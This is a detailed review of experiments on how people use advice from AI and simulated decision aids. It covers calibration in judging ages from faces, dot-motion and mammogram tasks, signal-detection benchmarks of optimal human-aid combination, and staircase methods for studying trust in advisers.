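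The calculation slightly overstates the role of chance because it treats every photograph as equally hard. When some are very easy and others very hard, a person's total varies less from one attempt to the next. Comparing each person's scores on two sets of 80 photographs avoids this problem. Among people without the AI, those who scored one standard deviation higher on one set scored 4.05 points higher on the other, on average. That figure would have been zero if the differences between people had been pure luck, and about 7.4 if they had been entirely real. This implies that the true standard deviation was about 5.5 points and that about 2.5% of people were better than the AI.

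The AI's score may also have been partly luck. It comes from at most 160 different photographs, so its standard error is at least three points. If the AI's accuracy over many photographs of this kind were 73%, around 7% of people would be more accurate, and if it were 79%, only about 0.5% would. The experimenters wanted an algorithm that the best participant could beat, and they probably got one, but only a handful of participants could beat it consistently.

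### Whether noisy ability scores could explain the calibration result

About half of the variation in measured ability was luck, which complicates the claim that calibration matters among people of equal ability. Suppose two participants both score 65% on the unaided photographs, but one has an average confidence of 85% and the other 70%. The second has the better calibration score. But the first may be more confident because she is better at the task and was unlucky with her 80 photographs. She would then gain less from the AI because she had less room to improve, and the regression would wrongly attribute the difference to calibration.

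*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows how easily this happens. Ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise on hot days, and controlling for temperature removes the link between them. But in simulations where the researcher had only people's noisy ratings of how hot it felt, controlling for those ratings left a significant link 92% of the time. The problem tends to be worst when 30% to 70% of the variation in the control variable is real rather than noise, a range that includes the ability scores here. A larger sample makes the problem worse because the false link becomes easier to detect.

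Caplin and colleagues reply that a false effect of this kind should also appear among people who never saw the AI. In the example, the less confident participant is actually less able, so she should also do worse without help on the other 80 photographs. But among the 239 people without the AI, accuracy was 0.19 points higher for each standard deviation of better calibration (standard error 0.44), so there was no sign of a hidden difference in ability.

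Hidden differences in ability probably explain little of the 1.35-point calibration effect. The gain from the AI rose by roughly 0.4 points for each point of lower ability, so explaining the whole effect would require better-calibrated people to be about 3.5 points less accurate without the AI. The 95% confidence interval for that difference goes no lower than −0.7, which could account for only about 0.3 points of the effect.

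Their second reply was to correct for noise. They randomly split each person's 80 unaided photographs into two halves, used the score from one half to predict the score from the other, and repeated this 10,000 times. The halves share a person's real ability but not her luck. The calibration effect remained after the correction, rising to 1.84 points with a standard error of 0.84, and the ability effect grew in size to −4.82. Part of the increase is a change of units, because scores from 40 photographs are more spread out, so a standard deviation covers more points.

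The correction almost eliminated the effect of general intelligence. Participants also solved up to 14 visual puzzles from a standard intelligence test. In the uncorrected regression, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the puzzles gained about one point less from the AI. After the correction, the difference was 0.01 points. The puzzle scores had probably reflected some of the ability to judge faces that the 80 photographs had failed to measure.

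### Better calibrated, or just less confident?

For an overconfident person, the calibration score is accuracy minus confidence, so among overconfident people with the same accuracy, the less confident are better calibrated. Since about four fifths of participants were overconfident, the result could mean that people who know their limits choose well when to follow the AI. It could also mean that less confident people follow any advice more often, which helped here because the AI was better than nearly all of them.

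These explanations predict different results for an algorithm that is worse than most people. Participants who know how good they are should still do well, while those who follow any advice should do badly. Underconfident participants could also help distinguish the explanations, because for them better calibration means more confidence. Caplin and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of under- and overconfidence (p = 0.34), but they had too few underconfident participants to learn much from the comparison.

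Another possibility is that seeing the AI's estimates changed how confident people were during the unaided blocks that followed. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether white blood cells were cancerous, with an AI that was right 94% of the time. One group saw cautious probabilities from the AI, another saw probabilities that matched its accuracy and were mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers. When the novices later worked alone, only the group that had seen cautious probabilities had become better calibrated, because they gave fewer extreme answers.

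If something similar happened with the faces, the participants who paid most attention to the AI would have gained the most from it and also become less confident in their unaided answers. Using the AI well would then have made them look better calibrated, whereas the claim is that better calibration helped them use it. This effect would not show up in a comparison of people who never saw the AI. Measuring confidence in the first block alone would avoid the problem, but 20 photographs per person is very few, and Caplin and colleagues do not report such a check.

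### Random access to the AI, but not random calibration

The experimenters decided at random who saw the AI's estimates, so the AI caused the average gain. They could not randomize ability or calibration, so the link between calibration and gain may reflect other differences between participants. Better-calibrated participants may also have been more careful, more comfortable with probabilities or more likely to read the optional explanation of what "calibrated" meant. Age, gender, ethnicity, birthplace and first language do not explain the result, since adding them to the regression left the calibration effect at 1.35. Martin, who co-authored the experiment, describes his own coefficients for radiologists as associations, not as effects of changing anyone's calibration.

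*Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026), a press release from INFORMS, the publisher of *Management Science*, suggests that training workers to be better calibrated could help them gain more from AI. Testing this would require an experiment that changes people's calibration and then gives them an algorithm.

In *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024), 117 people predicted others' incomes with advice from an AI. Before the main task, a random half practised and received feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. They became better calibrated and rejected correct advice less often than the rest, but accepted wrong advice about as often. Their final answers were more accurate, but so were their first answers, given before they saw the AI's advice. Those first answers were right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI, and the advice did not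 significantly improve on that. The feedback may have made them think harder about each case, so their better final answers are weak evidence that calibration helped them use the AI.

### The effect on inequality

Caplin and colleagues also estimated how much the AI narrowed the differences in accuracy between people. They measured these differences with the interquartile range, the gap in accuracy between the person a quarter of the way down the ranking and the person three quarters of the way down.

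| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' actual calibration | 5.84 points | 3.86 points |
| Perfect calibration (simulated) | 5.80 points | 2.30 points |

With participants' actual calibration, the AI reduced the gap by 34%. The last figure, 2.30 points, comes from a simulation in which everyone's confidence exactly equals their accuracy, and would mean a 61% reduction. The gap shrinks further in the simulation because the less able participants, who had the most to gain, were also among the worst calibrated, which limited how much they actually gained.

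All four figures are ranges of the accuracy that the regression predicts for each person. The actual scores varied more. If the scores of people without the AI follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation of 7.4 points implies an interquartile range of about ten points. Much of that spread is luck, which the regression smooths out.

The simulation assumes that calibration causes the difference in gain between better- and worse-calibrated people, so that anyone whose calibration improved would gain by the same amount. It also applies this assumption to a very large change, since the average participant was overconfident by more than ten points and the simulation reduces everyone's gap to zero.

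## Dot patterns and mammograms with an aid of fixed accuracy

Most participants in the age-guessing experiment would have done better by copying the AI on every face. But always copying is a poor rule when an algorithm is better than its user on some cases and worse on others. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) gave students such a task, with an algorithm that was right 70% of the time on every kind of item. Nearly all the students were more accurate than the algorithm on easy items and less accurate on hard ones.

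They did this without building an algorithm. Their software stored the correct answer to each item and recommended it 70% of the time, and recommended the wrong answer the other 30%. Psychologists call a source of advice like this a decision aid, or just an aid. Experimenters can choose the exact accuracy of a simulated aid, unlike that of the real model in the age task.

### Moving dots

The display shows 300 grey dots drifting in straight lines. Some move together, all to the left or all to the right, while the rest move in other directions. Participants say which way the group is going. The share of dots that move together, called the coherence, sets the difficulty. At a coherence of 25%, 75 dots move together, and at 1%, three do.

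In the *Supplement for the manuscript “Adapting to the algorithm”*, Liang and colleagues describe a pilot in which 34 students judged dots at coherences of 2%, 5%, 20% and 25%. Most were close to perfect at the two highest levels and barely above chance at 2%. At 5% they were right about 70% of the time, the accuracy planned for the aid, so the experimenters replaced that level with 1%. Every participant then saw the same four levels, whereas some other experiments adjust the difficulty for each person. In the main experiments, the typical participant was right on about 95% of easy items and 52% of hard ones.

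Dropping the 5% level removed the items on which person and aid would have been about equally good. Without them, the task tests whether people notice that some items are very easy and others almost impossible, but real cases are seldom so clearly divided.

### What the aid was worth

The best policy is to follow the aid on hard items only. Half the items were easy and half were hard, so a participant who does this gets the average of 95% and 70%, or 82.5%. One who ignores the aid gets the average of 95% and 52%, or 73.5%, and one who always follows it gets 70%. The last three rows of the table show what participants achieved in the two experiments in which they could ask for advice.

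| | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the aid | 95% | 52% | 73.5% |
| Always follow the aid | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Follow the aid on hard items only | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Second experiment (162 people) | 95% | 61% | 78% |
| Third experiment, no hint (32 people) | 95% | 63% | 79% |
| Third experiment, told the best strategy (33 people) | 92% | 65% | 78.5% |

Over all items, the typical participant working alone was more accurate than the aid, whereas in the age task the aid was more accurate. The aid could still add nine points because it was better on half of the items and participants could tell which half. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether advice is useful. An aid that was right on 88% of easy items and 52% of hard ones would also average 70%, but it would add nothing because it would be no better than the person on either kind of item.

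Real algorithms probably fall somewhere between these two aids. Liang and colleagues defend theirs on the grounds that an algorithm may use different clues from a person. For example, an image classifier might tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, and so fail on a picture that any person would find easy. But in the age task, the faces that were easy for people were partly the same as those that were easy for the AI, and an aid whose accuracy doesn't depend on difficulty at all is an extreme case. Liang and colleagues accept that some participants may have found their aid suspicious.

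### People asked for help too seldom

In the second experiment, participants pressed a key if they wanted the aid's recommendation, then waited one second for it to load. They knew the aid was right 70% of the time on both easy and hard items. There were 480 items, in six blocks of 80. All participants first practised on easy items, with feedback after each answer, and half also practised on hard ones.

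Participants mostly asked for advice where it made sense, on the hard items. Those who had practised on hard items asked on 40% of them and the others on 30%, while both groups asked on about 8% of easy items. On hard items, participants were right 67% of the time when they asked for advice, compared with 59% when they decided alone. Their overall accuracy was 78%, a gain of about half the nine points available.

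Most of the lost accuracy came from participants not requesting advice. When they requested it on a hard item, they usually followed it, with average agreement of at least 83% in every condition. Showing them their own accuracy after each block did not increase the number of requests overall.

The third experiment, with 65 people in the analysis, was meant to remove any doubt about what to do. After each block, everyone saw the aid's accuracy next to their own. Participants could earn a bonus of two Australian dollars for averaging at least 80% on easy items, and three more for exceeding 65% on hard items in at least two blocks. In earlier experiments, nobody had reached 65% on hard items without asking for a lot of advice. A random half of participants also read that they could get 70% of hard items right by using the aid selectively on them. After every block, they saw how much better or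 worse they would have done on the hard items if they had followed the aid on all of them.

The hint made little difference. People who received it asked for help on 56% of hard items and the others on 47%, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.19). The two groups were about equally accurate. The hinted group exceeded 65% in more blocks, 4.2 on average against 3.3, though this comparison seems to cover only the 50 people who earned the larger bonus. The group without the hint could have worked out the strategy themselves, since they also saw the aid's accuracy after every block.

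Overconfidence, the obvious explanation after the age task, fits badly here. After practice, participants predicted how many of 100 similar items they would get right. On hard items, 102 of 147 people underestimated their accuracy, even though it averaged only 53%. They seem to have known they were close to guessing, yet they asked for help on at most about half of the hard items.

Some of them may have thought it wasn't worth the wait. In the second experiment, participants could earn at most five Australian dollars for 480 items, about a cent each. Asking on all 240 hard items would have taken four minutes of waiting and earned about 45 cents more than guessing. In the third experiment, a participant who followed the aid on every hard item would have exceeded 65% in about four of the six blocks, twice as many as the bonus required, so participants could try less hard and still qualify.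 However, requests on hard items increased during the session, which one would not expect if people had stopped trying once they qualified.

Cost cannot fully explain the results either. In a pilot with 44 people, Liang and colleagues charged for each recommendation and mistakenly set the price at 70% of what a correct answer paid. Following the aid then earned nothing on average, and guessing was the better choice, but 37 of them bought advice at least once. Participants in the main experiments told the researchers that they wanted to compete with the aid and saw using it as a crutch. Others may have hoped to get better at the hard items with practice. These accounts are anecdotal, but any calculation that counts only correct answers would also leave out motives like these.

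Among 73 participants who requested advice on an easy item within the first 20 trials, those who happened to see the aid make more early errors did not clearly ask for advice less often on hard items later. Liang and colleagues think this is because everyone knew beforehand that the aid would be wrong 30% of the time. In other research, people have abandoned algorithms after seeing them make mistakes.

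### The same design with mammograms

Before letting people ask for advice, Liang and colleagues ran two experiments in which it appeared automatically. In one, 55 psychology students classified mammograms as cancerous or normal, though the published statistics imply that the analysis included only 50. In the other, 32 students judged moving dots. The two experiments had almost the same design, so comparing them provides a rare check on whether medical images give different results from abstract patterns.

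To set the difficulty of the mammograms, the researchers showed 470 images to 104 online workers and asked for an intuitive guess about each. They labelled an image easy if at least 70% of the workers were right, and hard if between 50% and 65% were. They removed the images that most workers got wrong and the few that fell between the two groups, which left 267. "Easy" therefore means easy for people with no medical training. The removed images included cancers that look normal to a lay person, which are the cases where good advice would help most.

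In half of the blocks, the aid marked half of the images with a red circle meaning "cancer", and 70% of the marked images did show cancer. In the dot version, the aid was an arrow pointing left, which was also correct 70% of the time. Students had practised only on easy items and received no feedback once the main task began.

On easy items, students were right 89% of the time with mammograms and 92% with dots, and the aid changed this very little. On hard items, advice raised accuracy by 13 points for mammograms but only 4 for dots, a difference much too large to be chance. Even so, students ended up with about the same accuracy on both tasks, 59% and 60%, well below the 70% they would have got by always agreeing with the aid.

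These results don't necessarily show that people lean more on advice about medical images, because the students reading mammograms tended strongly to answer "cancer" with or without the aid, presumably because missing a cancer seems worse than a false alarm. Most of them gave that answer more than 70% of the time. Suppose a student is guessing, answers "cancer" to 75% of hard images, and ignores the aid. In blocks without advice, where half of the images show cancer, she is right 50% of the time. On marked images, where 70% show cancer, she is right 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25% = 60% of the time, a gain of ten points without using the advice.

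The dot group had no such tendency. Those students answered "left" 46% of the time without advice and 61% with it, so the arrow changed their answers. The 13 points and the 4 points are therefore not comparable measures of reliance, and the students may have relied on the aid for dots at least as much as for mammograms. The paired experiments do show that, with both kinds of image, people ignored the aid on easy items and used it too little on hard ones. The readers were students who had practised on 44 mammograms, so this result may not hold for radiologists.

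The design was also flawed because a missing circle was as informative as a circle. Half of all the images showed cancer, but 70% of the marked ones did, so 70% of the unmarked ones must have been normal. Nobody told the students this, but some may have worked it out. In the later experiments, the aid could recommend either answer.

### Sensitivity

The mammogram result is hard to interpret because accuracy depends both on how well a person can tell cancer from normal tissue and on how readily she answers "cancer". Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, separates the two. It assumes that each image gives her some amount of evidence, which varies from image to image but is higher on average when cancer is present. She answers "cancer" when the evidence passes her threshold.

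Sensitivity, written d′ and read "d-prime", is the distance between the average evidence for the two kinds of image, in standard deviations. It can be computed from the hit rate (the share of cancers she calls cancer) and the false alarm rate (the share of normal images she calls cancer):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 1 and z(16%) ≈ −1. A reader who is guessing has a d′ of 0. A reader with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2. So does a reader with 98% hits and 50% false alarms, who tells the images apart equally well but has a much lower threshold. If half of the images show cancer, the reader with 84% hits is right 84% of the time and the one with 98% hits only 74%.

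Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, used this measure to work out how well a person and an aid could do together, and how far short of that people fall. Their participants judged whether blue or orange pixels were more common in a square image. Each pixel had a 52% chance of being one colour and a 48% chance of being the other. The cover story was that participants were geologists sorting samples of a made-up mineral. The task is hard only because people have to judge by eye, and a program that counted the 65,536 pixels in each image would practically never be wrong.

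The aid's answers came from random numbers rather than from counting pixels. For each image, the computer drew a number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1.5 if the image was mostly orange and −1.5 if it was mostly blue. The aid answered "orange" if the number was positive. This gave the aid a d′ of 3 and an accuracy of 93%. Participants saw its answer before the image, along with the size of the number, for example "Orange 2.14". They knew that the aid was right 93% of the time on average and that a bigger number meant it was more likely to be right.

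### The best a person and an aid can do together

The aid is 93% accurate on average, but its number shows how reliable each answer is. Given the two distributions, the odds that an image is orange are e^(3x) to 1 when the aid's number is x. The odds are about 600 to 1 for "Orange 2.14" but only about 3 to 1 for "Orange 0.4". A participant with a fairly clear impression of blue should accept the first answer and overrule the second.

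In general, the best way to combine two independent pieces of graded evidence is to add them up, weighting each by its d′. The combined sensitivity is

d′(ideal) = √( d′(person)² + d′(aid)² )

This follows from adding the person's evidence, with weight a, to the aid's, with weight b. The sum's mean differs between orange and blue images by a × d′(person) + b × d′(aid), and its standard deviation is √(a² + b²). The combined d′ is that difference divided by the standard deviation, and it is largest when a and b are proportional to d′(person) and d′(aid).

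A person with a d′ of 2 who responds without bias is right 84% of the time. Together with the aid, whose d′ is 3, they could reach a d′ of √(4 + 9) ≈ 3.6 and be right about 96% of the time. The exact weights given to the person and the aid hardly matter, since equal weights give (2 + 3)/√2 ≈ 3.5.

If the aid gives only a yes-or-no answer, the person can do slightly less well. She does best by lowering her threshold for "orange" after the aid answers "orange" and raising it after "blue". *Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a later paper on the same problem, sets out the calculation. The ideal shift is the logarithm of the odds that the aid is right, divided by the person's d′. An aid that is right 93% of the time has odds of about 14 to 1, so a person with a d′ of 2 should move her threshold by about 1.3 standard deviations. Together they would then have a d′ of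 about 3.3 and be right 95% of the time.

### How far people fell short

Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments, with 36 people in each analysis. Participants saw the aid's number in the first and third experiments, but only its answer in the second. In the third, they also had a running score and gained or lost five points on each image. Everyone judged 100 images with the aid and 100 without it, and learned after each answer whether it was correct.

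In the first experiment, the aid raised the hit rate from 82% to 90% and lowered the false alarm rate from 14% to 10%. Participants were thus right about 90% of the time with the aid, but they would have done better by copying it, since it was right 93% of the time by itself.

The researchers compared participants' sensitivity with the aid to the sensitivity that seven rules for combining the two judgments would have produced. The table gives the difference for all three experiments together. A positive number means the rule would have done better than the participants.

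| Rule | Rule's d′ minus participants' d′ |
|---|---|
| Weight the two sets of graded evidence by sensitivity (the ideal) | +1.00 |
| Give the two equal weight | +0.92 |
| Shift one's threshold by the ideal amount after the aid's answer | +0.69 |
| Answer "blue" only when person and aid both would | +0.46 |
| Leave every decision to whichever is more sensitive | +0.29 |
| When the two disagree, follow the aid 93% of the time | +0.11 |
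| When the two disagree, toss a coin | −0.27 |

A shortfall of 1.00 would take the person in the example from 3.6 to 2.6, or from about 4% of answers wrong to about 10%. The closest match was the rule of following the aid in 93% of disagreements. Psychologists call this probability matching, because people in other experiments often choose an option as often as it tends to be right. But participants can't have been following this rule, because they would then have almost always answered as the aid did, and they overruled it much more often than that.

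The number next to the aid's answer made no difference. Sensitivity rose by 0.48 and 0.58 in the two experiments that showed the number, and by 0.55 in the one that did not. Participants apparently ignored the number, although even a crude rule, such as overruling the aid only when the number was small, would have helped them.

Two explanations fitted the data about equally well. In one, people shift their threshold in the right direction but not far enough. The average shifts were 0.54 and 0.60 standard deviations, where 1.19 would have been ideal. In the other, each person defers to the aid in some fixed share of disagreements, regardless of how sure she is. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the threshold explanation, because the other fits only if people's rates of deferring are spread evenly from never to always. The results with moving dots also support the threshold explanation, since students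 overruled the aid on easy items, when they could be sure of themselves, and went along with it on hard ones.

The ideal formula also depends on the person and the aid making unrelated errors. Bartlett and McCarley could guarantee that, because their aid's evidence was random noise that had nothing to do with how the image looked. A real algorithm and a person look at the same picture and are often misled by the same things. If the two sets of evidence have a correlation of r, the ideal becomes

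d′(ideal) = √( [d′(person)² + d′(aid)² − 2r × d′(person) × d′(aid)] / (1 − r²) )

With sensitivities of 2 and 3 and a correlation of 0.5, the best possible combined sensitivity is about 3.06, hardly better than the aid's 3. If a radiologist gains little from combining her judgment with an algorithm's, it may be because little improvement was possible. It is harder to excuse accuracy below the algorithm's in this way, because she could have matched the algorithm by copying its answers, whatever the correlation.

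### Better aids, larger losses

*Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a doctoral thesis (Bartlett, 2018), reports three more experiments with the same images, in which the aid's judgment appeared as a raw number, a confidence rating, a likelihood ratio or a verbal description. Participants' sensitivity with the aid stayed far below the ideal in every format.

*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* compares aids that are right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. People performed close to the ideal with the worst aid and far below it with the better two, as we would expect if they always rely too little on the aid. A 60% aid has a d′ of only about 0.5, so a person with a d′ of 2 could reach at most 2.06 with its help and loses almost nothing by ignoring it. With a 96% aid, she could reach about 4.

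*Leaving money on the table* (2026) extends this to task difficulty. Its 127 participants did the task with and without an aid, and the aid's accuracy and the items' difficulty varied between participants. They fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most accurate and when the task was hardest. This is consistent with the dot experiments, in which students turned to the aid mainly on hard items but still used it too little on them. In both cases, people relied more on the aid when they needed it more, but the increase was too small.

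*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports a similar result from two experiments in which people did a classification task with aids of different quality. Their reliance on the aids was mostly close to what a rational model predicted, but people who were poor at the task and had a much better aid relied on it less than they should have.

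### From coloured squares to baggage

Sorting blue and orange squares is unlike a real job, and people might take an aid more seriously if its advice concerned something that matters. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022) tests this with coloured X-ray images of passengers' bags. Participants judged whether each bag contained a knife, with and without an aid that was again right 93% of the time and gave its answer in words.

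People did even worse with this aid than with the one for coloured squares. Of the rules tested, tossing a coin whenever they and the aid disagreed came closest to predicting their sensitivity. If they did this, their hit rate with the aid would be halfway between their unaided hit rate and the aid's. Three experiments gave similar results, although the researchers varied whether the advice came before or after the image, how sure participants could be of what the knife would look like, and how often a bag contained one.

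The shortfall therefore also occurs outside abstract patterns, and the abstract task seems to have understated it. The shortfall may be larger with knives because finding one requires a search. A participant who has looked over the bag without seeing a knife may trust her eyes even if the aid's answer is "knife", whereas a blue-and-orange square contains nothing in particular to look for. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, and the knife task was still a simulation, so a missed knife would not have hurt anyone.

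Checking identity documents gives a similar result. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, studied people deciding whether two images showed the same person, with help from a simulated facial recognition system. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed the data using the rules for combining judgments and found that people's performance came closest to the least efficient rules. In all five of the original experiments, people with the system's help were less accurate than the system alone.

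## Fitting the difficulty to each person, or the algorithm to the group

Within each experiment, the participants who judged faces, moving dots or coloured squares all worked at the same levels of difficulty. Stronger participants were right more often, so the same aid was less useful to them. Experimenters can avoid this by adjusting the difficulty for each person until everyone is right about equally often. Alternatively, they can give everyone the same items and train the algorithm to be worse than people, about as good, or better.

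### The staircase

A staircase is a rule that adjusts a task's difficulty based on the participant's answers. *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971), a paper on hearing tests, explains the version that the advice-taking experiments below use. The computer makes the task harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after any wrong answer. The count of correct answers restarts after each change.

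Suppose a participant has probability p of being right at the current level. The next change makes the task harder if her next two answers are both right:

P(harder) = p²

It makes the task easier if the first answer is wrong, or if the first is right and the second wrong:

P(easier) = (1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 1 − p²

At an easy level, where p is 0.9, the next change makes the items harder 81% of the time, compared with only 36% at a hard level, where p is 0.6. The difficulty therefore drifts towards the level where a change in either direction is equally likely. There, p² = 1/2 and p = √0.5 ≈ 0.707, so the participant ends up being right about 71% of the time.

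In the example below, an invented participant sees two boxes of dots and says which has more. One box has 200 + d dots and the other 200 − d, so a smaller d makes the task harder. The computer starts at d = 14 and changes d by two at a time.

| Trial | d | Answer | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | right | stay |
| 2 | 14 | right | harder |
| 3 | 12 | right | stay |
| 4 | 12 | right | harder |
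| 5 | 10 | right | stay |
| 6 | 10 | wrong | easier |
| 7 | 12 | wrong | easier |
| 8 | 14 | right | stay |
| 9 | 14 | right | harder |
| 10 | 12 | right | stay |
| 11 | 12 | right | harder |
| 12 | 10 | wrong | easier |

She is right on nine of the 12 trials, and d moves back and forth around 12. A more able participant would settle at a smaller d.

Other rules settle at different accuracy levels. If the computer waits for three correct answers in a row before making the task harder, accuracy settles where p³ = 1/2, or p = 79.4%. This takes longer because runs of three are rarer. In simulations reported in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, a staircase needed an average of 67 trials to change direction 20 times under the two-answer rule and 146 under the three-answer rule.

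Levitt's rule requires only that people do better as the task gets easier. It also adjusts the difficulty as a participant improves or tires during the session. But a participant who works out the rule can anticipate what comes next, and one who guesses throughout will make the task easier and easier. The experimenter must also be able to change the difficulty in small steps, which is simple when the task is to judge dots in a box but impossible with a particular bail case.

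### Judging an adviser without knowing the answers

Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, used this staircase to study how people decide whom to trust. Participants saw the two boxes for 160 milliseconds, chose one and stated their confidence. They then heard an adviser's opinion and could revise their choice and confidence. A program chose the advice, but each adviser had a woman's photograph and recorded voice and was not presented as an algorithm. Half of the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the rest received no feedback on individual answers.

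In the first experiment, with 46 participants, advisers were right 80% or 60% of the time. Some were always right when they said they were sure, while others were no more accurate when sure than when unsure. Participants put more trust in the accurate advisers and in those whose confidence indicated when they were right. Participants who got no feedback showed much the same pattern as those who did, although their trust ratings alone were less clear.

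How could people recognise good advice without learning the answers? One clue is agreement, since two people who are both usually right will usually agree. To separate agreement from accuracy, Pescetelli and Yeung ran a second experiment, again with 46 people, in which advice depended on whether the participant's first answer was right. The staircase made this possible, because they could expect about seven right answers and three wrong ones in every ten. Two of the four advisers were:

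| | Agrees when participant is right | Agrees when participant is wrong | Overall agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, often disagrees | 5.5 times in 7 | 0.5 times in 3 | 60% | 80% |
| Inaccurate, usually agrees | 5.5 times in 7 | 2.5 times in 3 | 80% | 60% |

These two advisers behave differently only when the participant is wrong. If a participant were right 90% of the time, the advisers' accuracy would differ by about seven percentage points instead of 20. Without a staircase, the most skilled participants could hardly have told the advisers apart.

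With feedback, participants trusted accurate advisers more, but they also gave some extra trust to advisers who agreed with them. Without feedback, only agreement affected their trust ratings. Accurate advisers still influenced their answers somewhat more, so participants may have picked up on accuracy without being able to report it.

In the third experiment, with 48 people in the analysis, all three advisers were right about 70% of the time and agreed with the participant equally often. But the first tended to agree when the participant was already sure, as someone with the same biases would. The second tended to agree when the participant was unsure, and the third showed neither tendency. People who got feedback trusted the first adviser least. People without feedback trusted that adviser most, though only the lead over the third adviser was statistically clear. They apparently used their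 own confidence in place of feedback, so an adviser who agreed with the answers they were surest of seemed competent.

If people judge algorithms in the same way, those who never learn the correct answers may put the most trust in an algorithm that shares their mistakes and is therefore least able to correct them.

Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, tested whether people also seek out such advisers. In nine experiments, with 360 people analysed in total, participants first worked with two advisers in turn and then chose between them on each trial. Some did the dot task with a staircase, while others answered questions about when historical events happened, whose difficulty was not controlled. The table shows how often they chose the first adviser named in each row, so 50% means no preference.

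| | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeing over less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Accurate over agreeing | 54% | 49% | 83% |

The figures of 45%, 49%, 52% and 54% could all be due to chance. When participants received feedback, they strongly preferred accuracy to agreement. Without feedback, they had no consistent preference, and individuals ranged from always choosing one adviser to always choosing the other.

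In the first row, people without feedback preferred the more accurate adviser for dots but not for dates. One reason may be that they were right 71% of the time on dots and only 59% on dates. If a person is right with probability a, an adviser is right with probability b, and their errors are unrelated, they agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

For dots, this gives 63% agreement with the better adviser and 54% with the worse one, and for dates, 55% and 52%. People who are close to guessing can therefore learn almost nothing about which adviser is better from how often each agrees with them. Participants in the dates task also had only 15 trials with each adviser to notice the difference, compared with 60 for dots. So the dates result doesn't show that people judge advice about history differently from advice about dots.

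### Reading the difficulty off a curve

An experimenter can also measure how each person's accuracy changes with difficulty before the main task, then set one fixed level for that person. In *Are you confident enough to act?*, Zajkowski, Bielecki and Marszał-Wiśniewska (2022) did this with moving dots. Each participant first judged 200 displays in which 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of the dots moved together. The researchers fitted a curve to the person's accuracy and response times, and used it to estimate what percentage of the dots had to move together for that person to be right 65% of the time. For example, someone who is right 58% of the time when 10% of the dots move together, and 72% of the time when 20% do, would get a level of about 15% if the curve is roughly straight between those points.

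The study involved no advice. It compared 30 people who readily act on their plans with 28 who tend to hesitate, according to a questionnaire. Both groups were right about two thirds of the time, but the first was 88% confident on average and the second 82%. Because accuracy was about equal, the gap in confidence can't be explained by one group seeing the dots better. Zajkowski and colleagues also checked that the two groups needed similar motion strengths, since equalizing accuracy could have hidden a difference in ability.

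Fitting a curve lets the experimenter aim for any accuracy, whereas a staircase can target only the few values that simple rules produce. But the curve requires many trials at difficulty levels the experimenter will never use. If the participant later improves or tires, the chosen level no longer gives the intended accuracy, while a staircase would adjust the difficulty.

### Photographs with noise, and classifiers trained to three levels

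Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, gave everyone the same kind of pictures and changed the algorithm. Participants sorted 256 photographs into 16 categories, such as chair, bear and bicycle. The researchers had degraded the pictures with noise that misaligns a photograph's coarse and fine patterns of light and dark, using eight levels that ranged from no noise to almost impossible to recognise.

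The algorithm was an image classifier already trained on ordinary photographs. Tejeda and colleagues trained it further on noisy ones and used a pilot study with 145 people to compare its accuracy with that of humans. Classifier A saw a tenth of the noisy training pictures once and was less accurate than the average person. Classifier B went through the whole set once and was about as accurate as the average person. Classifier C went through it ten times and was more accurate.

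Each participant worked with one classifier. It shaded each of the 16 categories according to the probability it assigned, so a single dark square meant that one category had nearly all the probability. Nobody told participants how accurate the classifier was, but they saw the correct answer after every picture and could learn this as they went.

In one version of the experiment, 75 people first answered alone, then saw the classifier's output and could change their answer. In the other, 60 people saw the output together with the picture on three quarters of the trials and worked alone on the rest. People with classifiers A, B and C were right 56%, 61% and 65% of the time in the first version and 57%, 62% and 68% in the second. The researchers found no evidence of a difference between the versions, though with only 20 or 25 people per classifier they could easily have missed a small one.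 The result is mildly reassuring for the many studies that ask for an answer before showing advice.

The 60 people who saw the output together with the picture gave no first answer, so Tejeda and colleagues used the unaided trials to estimate how likely each person was to get each picture right alone. Suppose that chance is 40%, the classifier is right, and people like her answer correctly 70% of the time with its help. If she takes its answer in a share s of disagreements,

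0.4 + 0.6 × s = 0.7

so s is 0.5. The estimates showed the same pattern as the direct record of changed answers in the other version. People followed the classifier more when they were unsure, when it was confident, and when it was more accurate overall.

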